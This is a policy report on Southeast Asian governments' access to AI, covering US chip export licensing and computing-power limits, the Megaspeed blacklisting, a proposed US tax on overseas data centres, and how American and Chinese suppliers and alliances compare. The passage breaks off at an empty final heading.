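In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. The second promise is more useful because a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic had to comply within hours in June. A partner that already has the code and the people to run it can keep the services running during the dispute, though it would have to write its own security fixes.

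A contract can prepare the customer for a government order, though it can't cancel one. Malaysia could ask for three things that don't need Washington's permission: a second model that takes over automatically when the main one fails, regular copies of its data in a format that other systems can read, and a yearly rehearsal of the move to another provider.

#### Is the definition too strict?

If a sovereign cloud cannot depend on foreign chips, hardly any country has one, so that definition is not much use to a procurement officer. In October 2025, the European Commission published a more practical framework that scores cloud providers on eight aspects of sovereignty, including law, operations and supply chain. A buyer can then require a higher score for a tax database than for a tourism website.

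After the June withdrawal, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argued for a looser definition in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He said sovereignty means being able to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which doesn't require a country to make everything itself. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, Chan applies much the same idea to Southeast Asia, arguing that dependence becomes a vulnerability when a country cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption.

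By Chan's test, an American-built cloud could be sovereign enough for most government work if the ministry holds the keys, a local company can run the system and a replacement model is ready. The critics are right about the most sensitive files, and about the label guaranteeing very little on its own.

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Malaysia cannot credibly threaten the United States over trade, but it has data centres that American cloud companies want to use. It has 55 in operation and more on the way, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt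 Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

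## US limits on AI data centres abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November limits who can buy or rent advanced American chips. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect on publication and is open to public comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to release it, according to the bureau's press release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to have the rule at all. The Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, was therefore carrying out a restriction that others had drafted.

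The rule also formally ended President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration had never enforced it.

### Two kinds of licence

A shipment of AI chips can now need a licence because of the country it is going to (a "country licence") or the customers the chips will serve (a "customer licence"). These names are used here for convenience, and BIS doesn't use them.

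The country licence applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if nobody from China is involved. BIS decides each application case by case. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials consider US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Thai company's chances therefore depend partly on what the Thai government does. Malaysia is the only buyer in Trump's cloud package that faces this requirement, because the Philippines and Brunei are not among the five countries. The commerce secretary can add countries.

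The customer licence applies worldwide. A supplier needs one if it knows that a data centre will give companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, North Korea, Iraq and the ASEAN members Cambodia and Myanmar among these countries. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is.

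#### How much computing power is too much

Both licences cover AI chips above a certain performance, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS rates each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of calculations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it is working with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

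A data centre reaches the limit when the chips it makes available to restricted companies add up to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

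All of a data centre's restricted customers share one limit. BIS counts buildings together if they share work over a network, so splitting the customers between two such buildings doesn't get around the limit.

The limit is low for an industry that installs chips by the tens of thousands, and less than half of what Biden's rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence. Companies can still do serious work within it. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A similar training run would take about five months on 757 H100s, one chip short of the limit. The strongest models of 2026 need far more computing power, so the rule does much more to slow the leading Chinese laboratories than to stop Chinese companies from training useful models.

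#### Exemptions and deadlines

The exemption for American companies, including subsidiaries of American parents, covers only the country licence. They still need the customer licence.

Another exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. A data centre can provide any amount of computing power to a Chinese company for this purpose if the supplier reports it to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and A&O Shearman notes that anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software is excluded. Shipments on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

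Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define how much computing power counts as "significant", though 12 million TPP is the obvious guess.

BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that Washington could respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. A careless data centre operator in Johor could therefore lead to import restrictions that hurt Malaysian furniture exporters.

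#### A doubtful legal basis

BIS used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the customer never receives a chip. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale question whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it.

BIS also now claims that some of this renting was illegal all along. In October 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, even if the chips went to a third country. It now interprets those words to cover chips in, say, Singapore if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS says companies that broke the ban under this interpretation "should" report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", and the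 bureau's earlier advice makes them look weaker still. A data centre operator might well win in court, but it would have to sue the agency that decides whether it can get more chips.

### Three data centres under the rule

The cases below use invented companies and round numbers.

#### An American hyperscaler in Johor

An American cloud company could install 10,000 B200 chips in Johor without a country licence. Its supplier would send BIS a monthly report listing the buyer, the buyer's ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its performance and the quantity. The company would then be free to serve a Malaysian ministry, a Singapore bank or a Japanese carmaker.

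If the company rents 300 of the B200s in Johor to Chinese companies, that comes to 10.8 million TPP, which is under the 12 million limit. If it rents them another 34, it passes the limit and needs a customer licence, just as a Malaysian company would. It might also pass the limit with only 300 rented in Johor, if that site shares work with the company's data centre in Singapore, where Chinese customers use another 100 B200s. BIS would then count all 400 chips, or 14.4 million TPP.

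#### A Malaysian operator with local customers

A Malaysian company orders 50 servers, each with eight H200 chips, for hospitals and banks in Kuala Lumpur. It has no Chinese customers, but its supplier still needs a country licence. The supplier must also collect evidence of how the company checks its customers, including who owns them. If the company can't or won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

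If the Malaysian company has good records, its application should be easy to approve, but BIS has not promised to favour such applications. Its American competitor in Johor doesn't have to wait for a decision. The Malaysian company can keep using the chips it already has, but it would need a licence to sell them to another Malaysian company.

If an American cloud company owns the servers and the Malaysian company provides only the building, power and cooling, the American exemption probably applies and the Malaysian company doesn't need the licence. It would still make money, but as a landlord, which is awkward for a government that wants local companies to run its sovereign cloud.

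#### A Singapore operator with a Chinese tenant

A Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company that is training a language model. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the Singapore company must get a licence by 17 February to be sure of future supplies. Any new chips for the Chinese company would need both a country licence and a customer licence.

The tenant can't avoid the rule by signing through a Singapore subsidiary, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent. It also can't hire a local start-up to train the model, because the rule covers indirect access. It could stay just under the limit by cutting its order to 757 chips, but if those chips make up more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS's reading of the 2023 ban applies instead.

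One such deal is already in trouble. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report published by CNA, some bankers have since stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance may drop out. ByteDance could use the recommender exemption for the software that picks TikTok videos, but not for its chatbots.

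The rule covers exported chips, so it does not apply to data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review notes that the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips there.

### Megaspeed and the halt in shipments

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive on 12 November, after reports linked him to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The two are not related. US officials suspect she is a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this, and the American broadcaster NPR said it could not verify the claims.

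The investigation of Megaspeed began long before the scandal. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department began it in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list. The Justice Department is leading a parallel criminal investigation, which the two departments announced in the week before the blacklisting. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that Alice Huang left in 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

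On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that suppliers can't sell controlled goods to without a licence. For these seven, suppliers need a licence for everything under US export rules, not just AI chips, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS did not have to prove that they had smuggled anything, and the criminal case will need much stronger evidence than the listing did.

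Pereira reports in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* a dispute over whether the listing covers chips made outside the United States. If it didn't, the listing would be much less effective, since most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But BIS has kept an older rule that extends its controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so the listing probably covers them.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day of the listing. It said it had Trump's backing and assurances from senior officials that his return posed no risk to national security.

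#### Nvidia goes further than the rule

Around the same time, buyers in the four ASEAN countries under the new rule learned that Nvidia had halted server shipments from companies that build its chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. CNA reported this, citing three unnamed people, and Nvidia declined to comment. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

The rule does not require such a halt. Suppliers can still ship with a licence, and to American companies without one. Nvidia was apparently being cautious, which is understandable because it had just lost and regained its chief executive over a Chinese connection. But for a hospital in Bangkok waiting for a server, the halt has the same effect as a ban.

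Nvidia has good reason to want the shipments to resume. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before. (This overstates the region's purchases, because Nvidia also books some of its Taiwanese and Chinese sales there.)

The uncertainty also affects data centres that already have their chips. An executive at a cloud provider complained of a "new rule but no guidance on execution", as the 90 days ran out and nobody knew how to apply for a licence. If operators still don't know how to apply in January, some will probably drop their Chinese customers to be safe.

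### "Trustworthy" buyers

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, said that trustworthy buyers would keep their access to American technology.

This assurance fits the rule, which Katten stress is not a ban on American chips. But BIS issues the licences, and the State Department is only one of the agencies it consults. The rule also doesn't define a trustworthy buyer. The assurance will mean very little unless BIS starts approving chips for Malaysian and Thai companies with no Chinese customers before the 90 days end.

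A separate US rule gave the United Arab Emirates a more definite assurance in July. Shipments there also need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. Some buyers don't need a licence at all because Washington has approved them in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Malaysia could ask for the same terms in its talks with Washington about the chip restrictions.

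#### Singapore and China

Singapore was still conducting its own investigation of Megaspeed after the US listing, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Its general position dates from February 2025, when the minister Tan See Leng told Parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using their links with Singapore to get around them. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up.

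This position lets Singapore act against dishonest companies without enforcing US export controls on BIS's behalf. The new rule makes the position harder to maintain. A Singapore company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer hasn't deceived anyone and may not have broken Singapore law, but BIS now wants it to get an American licence. BIS also considers a country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so if Singapore refuses to help, its other companies could find licences harder to get.

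In its best-known response, China called the espionage allegations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That response did not address the rule itself. China has long objected to American chip controls as an abuse of national security, and it has been pushing its companies to use Chinese chips. According to CNA's report, the leading Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia, especially early in model training. Losing rented chips in Southeast Asia would therefore hurt them now and give Beijing another argument for doing without American suppliers.

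### The "tremendous tax"

The day after the BIS rule took effect, Trump threatened to tax American companies' overseas data centres because, he said, China "will take all of them". He may have meant that China could seize the buildings in a war, or that Chinese companies would end up using them. Both fears have some basis. A data centre in Southeast Asia is much closer to China's armed forces than one in Ohio, and Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in the region for years. But the rule already deals with renting, and a tax would make the buildings more expensive without keeping anyone out of them.

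Trump didn't say what he would tax or at what rate. The choice of what to tax matters as much as the rate. Suppose an American company spends $1 billion on a data centre that earns $100 million a year in profit. A 20 per cent tax on the construction cost would take $200 million at the start, and the company might not build at all. The same rate on profit would take $20 million a year, and the company would probably still build. Trump also didn't say whether American companies would have to pay the tax on data centres they already own abroad.

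#### Could he impose it?

Trump has often used tariffs to bypass Congress, which alone can impose federal taxes. But tariffs apply to goods entering the United States, so they do not cover a data centre in Johor. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the emergency powers law he had used to impose many of his tariffs did not authorise them.

In January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips. It applies to Nvidia's H200s when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. He could try the same with chips for American data centres abroad, but BIS would first have to make those chips travel through the United States, and it has just exempted American companies from needing a licence in Malaysia.

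Congress has more options, but the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, so it could not tax servers as they leave the country. It could tax the profits of American data centres abroad more heavily. American tax law already somewhat favours building at home. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new servers in the first year, unless the servers are used mainly abroad.

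Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have little reason to help Trump. A tax that brought data centres back to the US would put some of them in towns that have been voting against them. The idea was new even to Trump's staff, and no bill or executive order seems to have followed by early December. For now, companies should treat it as a sign of what the president wants and focus much more on the BIS rule, which is already in force.

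### Which data centres would pay?

Trump spoke of American companies that build data centres abroad, a description that fits some of the ways American AI reaches Southeast Asia much better than others.

The tax would most clearly apply to new data centres that American companies build and own abroad, like the cloud regions Amazon and Microsoft already have in Malaysia. But hyperscalers also rent a good deal of space from local developers. If the tax fell only on companies that build, an American company could avoid it by having a Malaysian developer put up the building and then leasing it, and could still install the same American chips in the same part of Johor.

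Brunei's planned data centre has a Bruneian owner, which on the natural reading would pay no tax. Trump is also unlikely to have meant to tax Vertiv, the American company in line for the main contract, because his White House had announced the sale two days earlier. Vertiv would, however, arguably be helping to "build" a data centre overseas.

Whether the US tax meant to protect American AI would apply to the Philippine and Malaysian government clouds depends on which data centres house them. A cloud that uses American software in a Malaysian company's data centre would probably not owe the tax. If an American company built a new data centre for the cloud, it would owe the tax and try to pass it on in its prices, so a Philippine ministry could pay more for American AI.

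### Does Washington contradict itself?

Malaysia is the clearest example of how the BIS rule and the tax could work against the US offer. Under the BIS rule, only American companies can bring advanced chips into the country without a country licence, which makes them the easiest suppliers to use. The tax would apply to those companies if they built data centres there. A Malaysian company would avoid the tax but need the licence. With both policies in place, Malaysia could get advanced American chips only with a delay or extra cost imposed by the US government, which would be urging it to buy them.

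The export programme makes this worse because the government could lend money for an American data centre abroad and then tax the company for building it. Trump told ASEAN leaders on 17 November that he wanted to work with them on AI, but within about ten days Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four of their countries.

Defenders of the administration can reply that a seller who can check where its goods end up can safely sell more of them. Before the rule, an official who worried that chips in Malaysia would serve Chinese companies could do little except oppose the sale. Now the official can approve it on condition that the operator checks its customers. The Emirates' favourable terms and the November agreement to let American companies sell chips to Qatar are evidence that Washington approves large sales to governments with which it has reached agreements.

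The tax could be consistent with Trump's offer, because he may want American companies to keep their own largest data centres at home and sell equipment and software to foreigners who build theirs. The Brunei project fits that approach almost exactly, since American companies would get the sales while Brunei owned the building and carried the risk. Congress could also exempt data centres that mainly serve the country they are in, which would protect most of what Trump offered in Manila.

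This defence works fairly well for the BIS rule. Selling sensitive technology to some customers and refusing others is normal, and the worst current problems come from missing guidance and a nervous supplier. BIS could fix much of this by explaining how to apply and approving the easy cases quickly.

Nobody in the administration has proposed exempting local service from the tax, and an exemption would be hard to write. A cloud region in Johor may serve a Malaysian ministry, a Singapore bank and an American games company on the same machines in the same hour. Congress would have to decide how much of that counts as local, and companies would have to prove it every year. Until there is an exemption, an American company bidding for Malaysia's cloud has a reason to prefer a data centre that someone else owns, and a ministry has a reason to settle in the contract who would pay the tax if it is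 ever imposed.

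## Southeast Asia's choice between US and Chinese suppliers

A Southeast Asian government that finds Washington's terms too uncertain can turn to China, as many of the region's companies already have. But a government that switches will have to worry about its Chinese supplier instead, unless it can leave that one too.

### When a purchase becomes a dependence

Chan considers a customer dependent on a supplier if replacing it would be slow, unaffordable or seriously disruptive. By this test, a ministry is dependent if it could switch clouds over a weekend but only at ten times the price, or if it could switch cheaply but would need three years.

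Most ordinary trade doesn't make a country heavily dependent on one supplier. Malaysia imports nearly all its wheat, but several countries sell similar grain, so losing one of them would be only an inconvenience.

Dependence is also different from diplomatic alignment, or which power a government sides with. Indonesia has no military alliances, but an Indonesian ministry that keeps all its records in one company's cloud may be stuck with that company for years. A Philippine agency that could run its software on any of three clouds does not depend on any one of them, even though the Philippines is a US ally.

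The result depends on what the government is buying. A ministry can replace an AI model in days if its programmers planned for it. Moving to another cloud means copying years of records, rewriting software and retraining staff. Chips are the hardest to replace, because few companies make powerful ones and programmers have to rework software written with Nvidia's tools before it can run on Huawei's chips. Chan warns that an agency may start with a cheap trial and find out later that moving its system elsewhere costs too much, so it should apply the test before the trial.

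### What China is selling

China's best-known AI products are open-weight models, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies let anyone download for free. The companies also sell online access to these models at a fraction of Western prices, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a Jakarta think tank, told the magazine that Indonesian developers think Anthropic's Claude is the better model but "they will always pick the cheapest one". American models' share of downloads from sites such as Hugging Face has fallen from 60 to 16 per cent in four years. That figure excludes the strongest American models, which nobody can download, so it is a much better guide to the use of free models than to the whole market.

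Chinese companies also have a large cloud business in the region. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent report 37 "availability zones" in Southeast Asia, against 30 for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. (A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and connections, so that a fault in one zone doesn't stop the others.) This lead matters less for AI than for ordinary cloud services, because some of the Chinese zones can't run AI.

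Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up that makes virtual worlds, estimates that Alibaba's cloud servers have cut its costs by 70 to 80 per cent. It uses Alibaba's Qwen models for its characters, which its engineers find livelier than those they get from Meta's models. For writing software, it uses an American product, Claude Code. Its chief executive, Alvin Yap, guesses that about half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models and that the rest use only Western ones.

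In October 2025 China and ASEAN signed an upgrade of their free trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur, adding chapters on the digital economy, the green economy and supply chains. The upgrade doesn't oblige any ASEAN government to buy Chinese AI, and most computer equipment already moved around the region without tariffs. A company like Alibaba benefits mainly from the common rules for digital business, which also help American companies operating in the region.

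It is unclear how long Chinese companies will keep releasing free models. Alibaba's newest Qwen models are closed and available only by subscription, and MiniMax's licence gives it a cut of especially profitable uses. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai still publish their models. A government that builds its services on free Chinese models may have to pay for their replacements.

### The two offers side by side

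| | American suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Usually higher, especially for the strongest models | Open-weight models free to download; cheap online access |
| Capability | The strongest models, mostly available only through a cloud | Some months behind, but the largest free models |
| Local languages | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Cloud zones in the region | 30 | 37, not all able to run AI |
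| Advanced chips | American companies exempt from the US country licence | US limits on Nvidia chips; legal risk in using Huawei's |
| Legal exposure | US disclosure orders and export controls | Chinese intelligence law, and US export controls too |

The usual argument for the free Chinese models is their size. DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion. Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, told The Wire China that his firm wants the biggest model and that Western companies don't offer an open one. But comparing V4 with Gemma overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Google built Gemma to run on modest hardware and keeps its strongest models closed. Very large models also typically use only a small part of their parameters for each word.

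A free model of that size is also expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, V4 would fill 1.6 terabytes of chip memory. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a ministry would need 12 of them just to load the model, or perhaps half as many with heavy compression. If it bought the chips through a Malaysian company, the supplier would need an American export licence, and running the Chinese model on them would then depend on US approval.

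Huawei's chips don't require that licence, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using its Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, even outside the United States. Malaysia considered them anyway. A government that uses Huawei's chips but also wants Nvidia's would risk being refused a licence, because American officials consider its cooperation when they decide on licences.

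How well a model handles local languages depends less on the supplier's nationality than on whether somebody has done the extra training. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to the region's languages and cultures. Language also affects price, because providers generally charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with a low listed price can still be expensive to use in Burmese or Khmer, since many models break text in those languages into several times as many tokens as the same text in English.

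US and Chinese suppliers carry more similar legal risks than either side admits. An American cloud company has to obey American disclosure orders, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company probably has less chance than an American one of fighting such a demand in court. A ministry can keep its files out of reach of both countries' laws by running a downloaded model on its own servers, though a Chinese model's answers may still be censored.

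### Who has joined what

The US and China have also each founded an international group, Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) respectively. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and aims to promote international cooperation and governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

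Published membership figures differ because the groups have grown and because Pax Silica has two documents. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). Some reports give a figure of 35, which is the number that signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members that signed the declaration. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes it as a statement of serious intent that doesn't bind countries the way a treaty would.

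WAICO began with 29 countries on 16 July 2026. Five were ASEAN states: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar (The Business Times, *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*). Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Brunei, signed at the end of the month. Brunei's membership has been in some doubt, but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that its communications minister signed on 31 July, and a September list in The Jakarta Post includes it among 37 members.

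| | In Pax Silica | Not in Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| **In WAICO** | None | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam |
| **Not in WAICO** | Philippines, Singapore | Thailand, Timor-Leste |

The table follows the September list and may be one country out of date. In November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said China had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's (2026) blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*.

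A country can apparently belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, although the empty box makes them look like rival camps. Kazakhstan was a founding member of WAICO, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also names it as a member of Pax Silica.

Malaysia and Brunei are better evidence that governments don't yet have to choose, because neither the US nor China seems to have made them pick a side first. Malaysia helped found WAICO in July, was considering Huawei chips in September, and invited American companies to compete for its government cloud in November. Brunei signed up to WAICO and less than four months later intended to spend nearly $1 billion with American suppliers.

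This evidence is limited because joining WAICO requires very little of a government and doesn't commit it to buying anything, and the American projects in both countries are still plans. The choice is harder within each project. Malaysia can buy from both powers, but a Malaysian ministry that takes a package from the US export programme has to keep majority-Chinese companies out of that system.

### The dispute over New Clark City

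In the Philippines, the argument about Pax Silica is largely about land. The country joined the group in April but has not signed an agreement with the United States on an industrial hub of about 1,620 hectares at New Clark City in Tarlac, north of Manila. The hub would do some of the AI supply chain's manufacturing and processing.

Students walked out in protest on 13 November, and thousands of people protested in Manila on 16 November, the day before Trump arrived, according to IBTimes UK's *Thousands Protest in Manila Against US-Led Pax Silica AI Hub*. Maninging Vilog, who teaches and campaigns for the Indigenous Aeta people, says in CBS News' *Protests against planned AI hub in Philippines flare ahead of Trump's visit* that Pax Silica serves only the United States.

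Human Rights Watch found that officials had marked about 40 Aeta homes, with around 200 residents, for relocation. The community applied for recognition of its ancestral land in 1994 and is still waiting. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Philippines Visit Faces Fresh Backlash Over Pax Silica Project* reports that officials had also identified 92 affected people in a nearby district, including farmers afraid of losing their fields. Daily Tribune's *DFA mum on Pax Silica signing ahead of Trump's Manila visit* (2026) says the Pax Silica project will displace thousands. The government says it will build only in designated areas and will help anyone who has to move. It is targeting more than $40 billion of investment and about 130,000 jobs.

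Marcos confirmed on 18 November that there would be no Pax Silica signing during Trump's visit. "We are not covering that on this trip," he said, in SunStar's *Marcos, US envoy rule out Pax Silica signing during Trump visit*. The US ambassador had said on 7 November, before the walkouts and the large Manila protest, that no major announcement was planned for the summit (SunStar's *US envoy* (2026)). Those protests therefore probably didn't cause the decision, though protests in June may already have made officials cautious. Trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo said the reason was that a signing would overshadow what the Philippines was promoting as host of ASEAN. Manila was also still waiting for Washington's reply to its draft. The Board of Investments, the Philippine agency that courts investors, still expected a signing before the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition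 to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

Speaking in Shenzhen two days later, Marcos defended the hub. "Members of ASEAN should not be only customers of AI," he said in Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). He also said the site would have no data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the published projections. In one, the hub needs around three gigawatts of electricity, roughly a fifth of peak demand on the Luzon grid and about as much as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses on average. Factories that assemble and test chips are unlikely to need that much. In June, Gulf News' *Philippines* listed data centres among the investments the project might attract, so the projection may come from an earlier plan. The government could clarify this by publishing a new projection.

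Marcos is right that a country that makes something American companies need has more to bargain with than one that only buys. But the hub would not make Philippine ministries less dependent on American models or chips, and the Aeta families would bear much of the burden of whatever bargaining power it brings.

### Which power Southeast Asians trust

The most quoted evidence on regional opinion comes from *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. The survey questioned 2,008 people online between 5 January and 20 February, asking which power ASEAN should choose if "forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals". China got 52 per cent and the United States 48, a reversal of the 2025 result.

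Respondents trusted the United States slightly more than China, however. 44.0 per cent were confident that the United States would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance, compared with 39.8 per cent for China and 65.6 per cent for Japan. The two results are compatible, since a person can distrust a large neighbour and still think it unwise to side against it. Only 6.3 per cent thought ASEAN had to choose between the two powers, while 55.2 per cent wanted it to become more resilient and united.

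Preferences varied widely around the regional average. In Indonesia, 80.1 per cent of respondents chose China, while 76.8 per cent in the Philippines chose the United States. These preferences also explain little about which group each government joined. Most respondents in Cambodia, Myanmar and Vietnam preferred the United States, but all three governments joined WAICO. In Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, 66.3 per cent chose China, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier.

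Lin and colleagues recruited people in business, government, research, the media, civil society and international organisations, and screened them for their knowledge of ASEAN, so the results don't represent the views of ordinary Southeast Asians. They weighted each country equally because each has an equal say in ASEAN, so about 66 respondents from Timor-Leste counted as much as 236 from Indonesia. Weighting the same answers by population would raise China's share to about 57 per cent, mostly because of Indonesia.

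The survey also closed a week before the United States attacked Iran, as The Straits Times' *China returns as S-E Asia's preferred superpower* (2026) notes, and months before Washington withdrew Anthropic's models and tightened its chip rules. Its questions on trust and alignment don't mention AI, and somebody who trusts Japan most may still use ChatGPT. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 76 per cent of Indonesians and 72 per cent of Malaysians it surveyed don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway.

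### Three strategies

#### Align with a trusted supplier

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Simanjuntak (2026). He wants countries to rely on a strong partnership with the United States. The best case for his position is economic. No Southeast Asian state can build the whole chain from chips to models, and a small country that tries will spend a great deal on technology worse than what it could buy. A close partner can also expect better access, and the Philippines has the promise of an industrial hub that it could hardly have got by staying neutral.

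Singapore's experience is the best objection. It helped found Pax Silica. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reports that on 15 November it joined nine other countries in signing the group's San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding AI supply chains. The US press release on the new chip rule, which makes Singapore subject to licences, is dated the same day. Brunei, which had joined China's organisation, isn't on the licence list. American officials were worried about chips leaking to China, and a friendly country with many data centres worries them more than a less friendly one with few. Washington's partners were also affected in June, when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. India, another Pax Silica member, later asked for reassurance that this wouldn't happen again.

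#### Keep several suppliers

Chan argues for "resilient access", which means keeping real alternatives and the practical ability to switch between them. Competition between the US and China can lower prices, and a customer that can switch gets better terms from both. Jeff Shi of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which sells one of the alternatives, makes a similar case in The Business Times' *South-east Asia uniquely positioned to capitalise on AI boom* (2026), calling the freedom to choose from both countries a key opportunity for the region.

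Using both an American and a Chinese supplier doesn't help much if each does a different job. An agency that runs its tax system on Microsoft's cloud and its traffic cameras on Huawei's depends on both companies and has no fallback for either. A fallback has to be able to take over the same work. American and Chinese systems are often incompatible, so engineers have to maintain two versions of the software, learn two sets of tools and check both for security holes.

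A ministry that pays $10 million a year for its main system, for example, might pay another $10 million to run a complete duplicate. If it expects a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its main supplier, the duplicate is worth buying only if the loss would cost more than $200 million. A cheaper fallback, with regular copies of the data and a tested open-weight model that can handle urgent work, might cost $1.5 million a year and would pay for itself if a cut-off cost more than $30 million. A national tax office might justify the full duplicate, but most agencies should choose the cheaper fallback.

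A ministry can keep both an American and a Chinese model ready, but if both run on Nvidia chips, it still depends on one supplier for the part that is hardest to replace.

#### Build capacity and the ability to refuse

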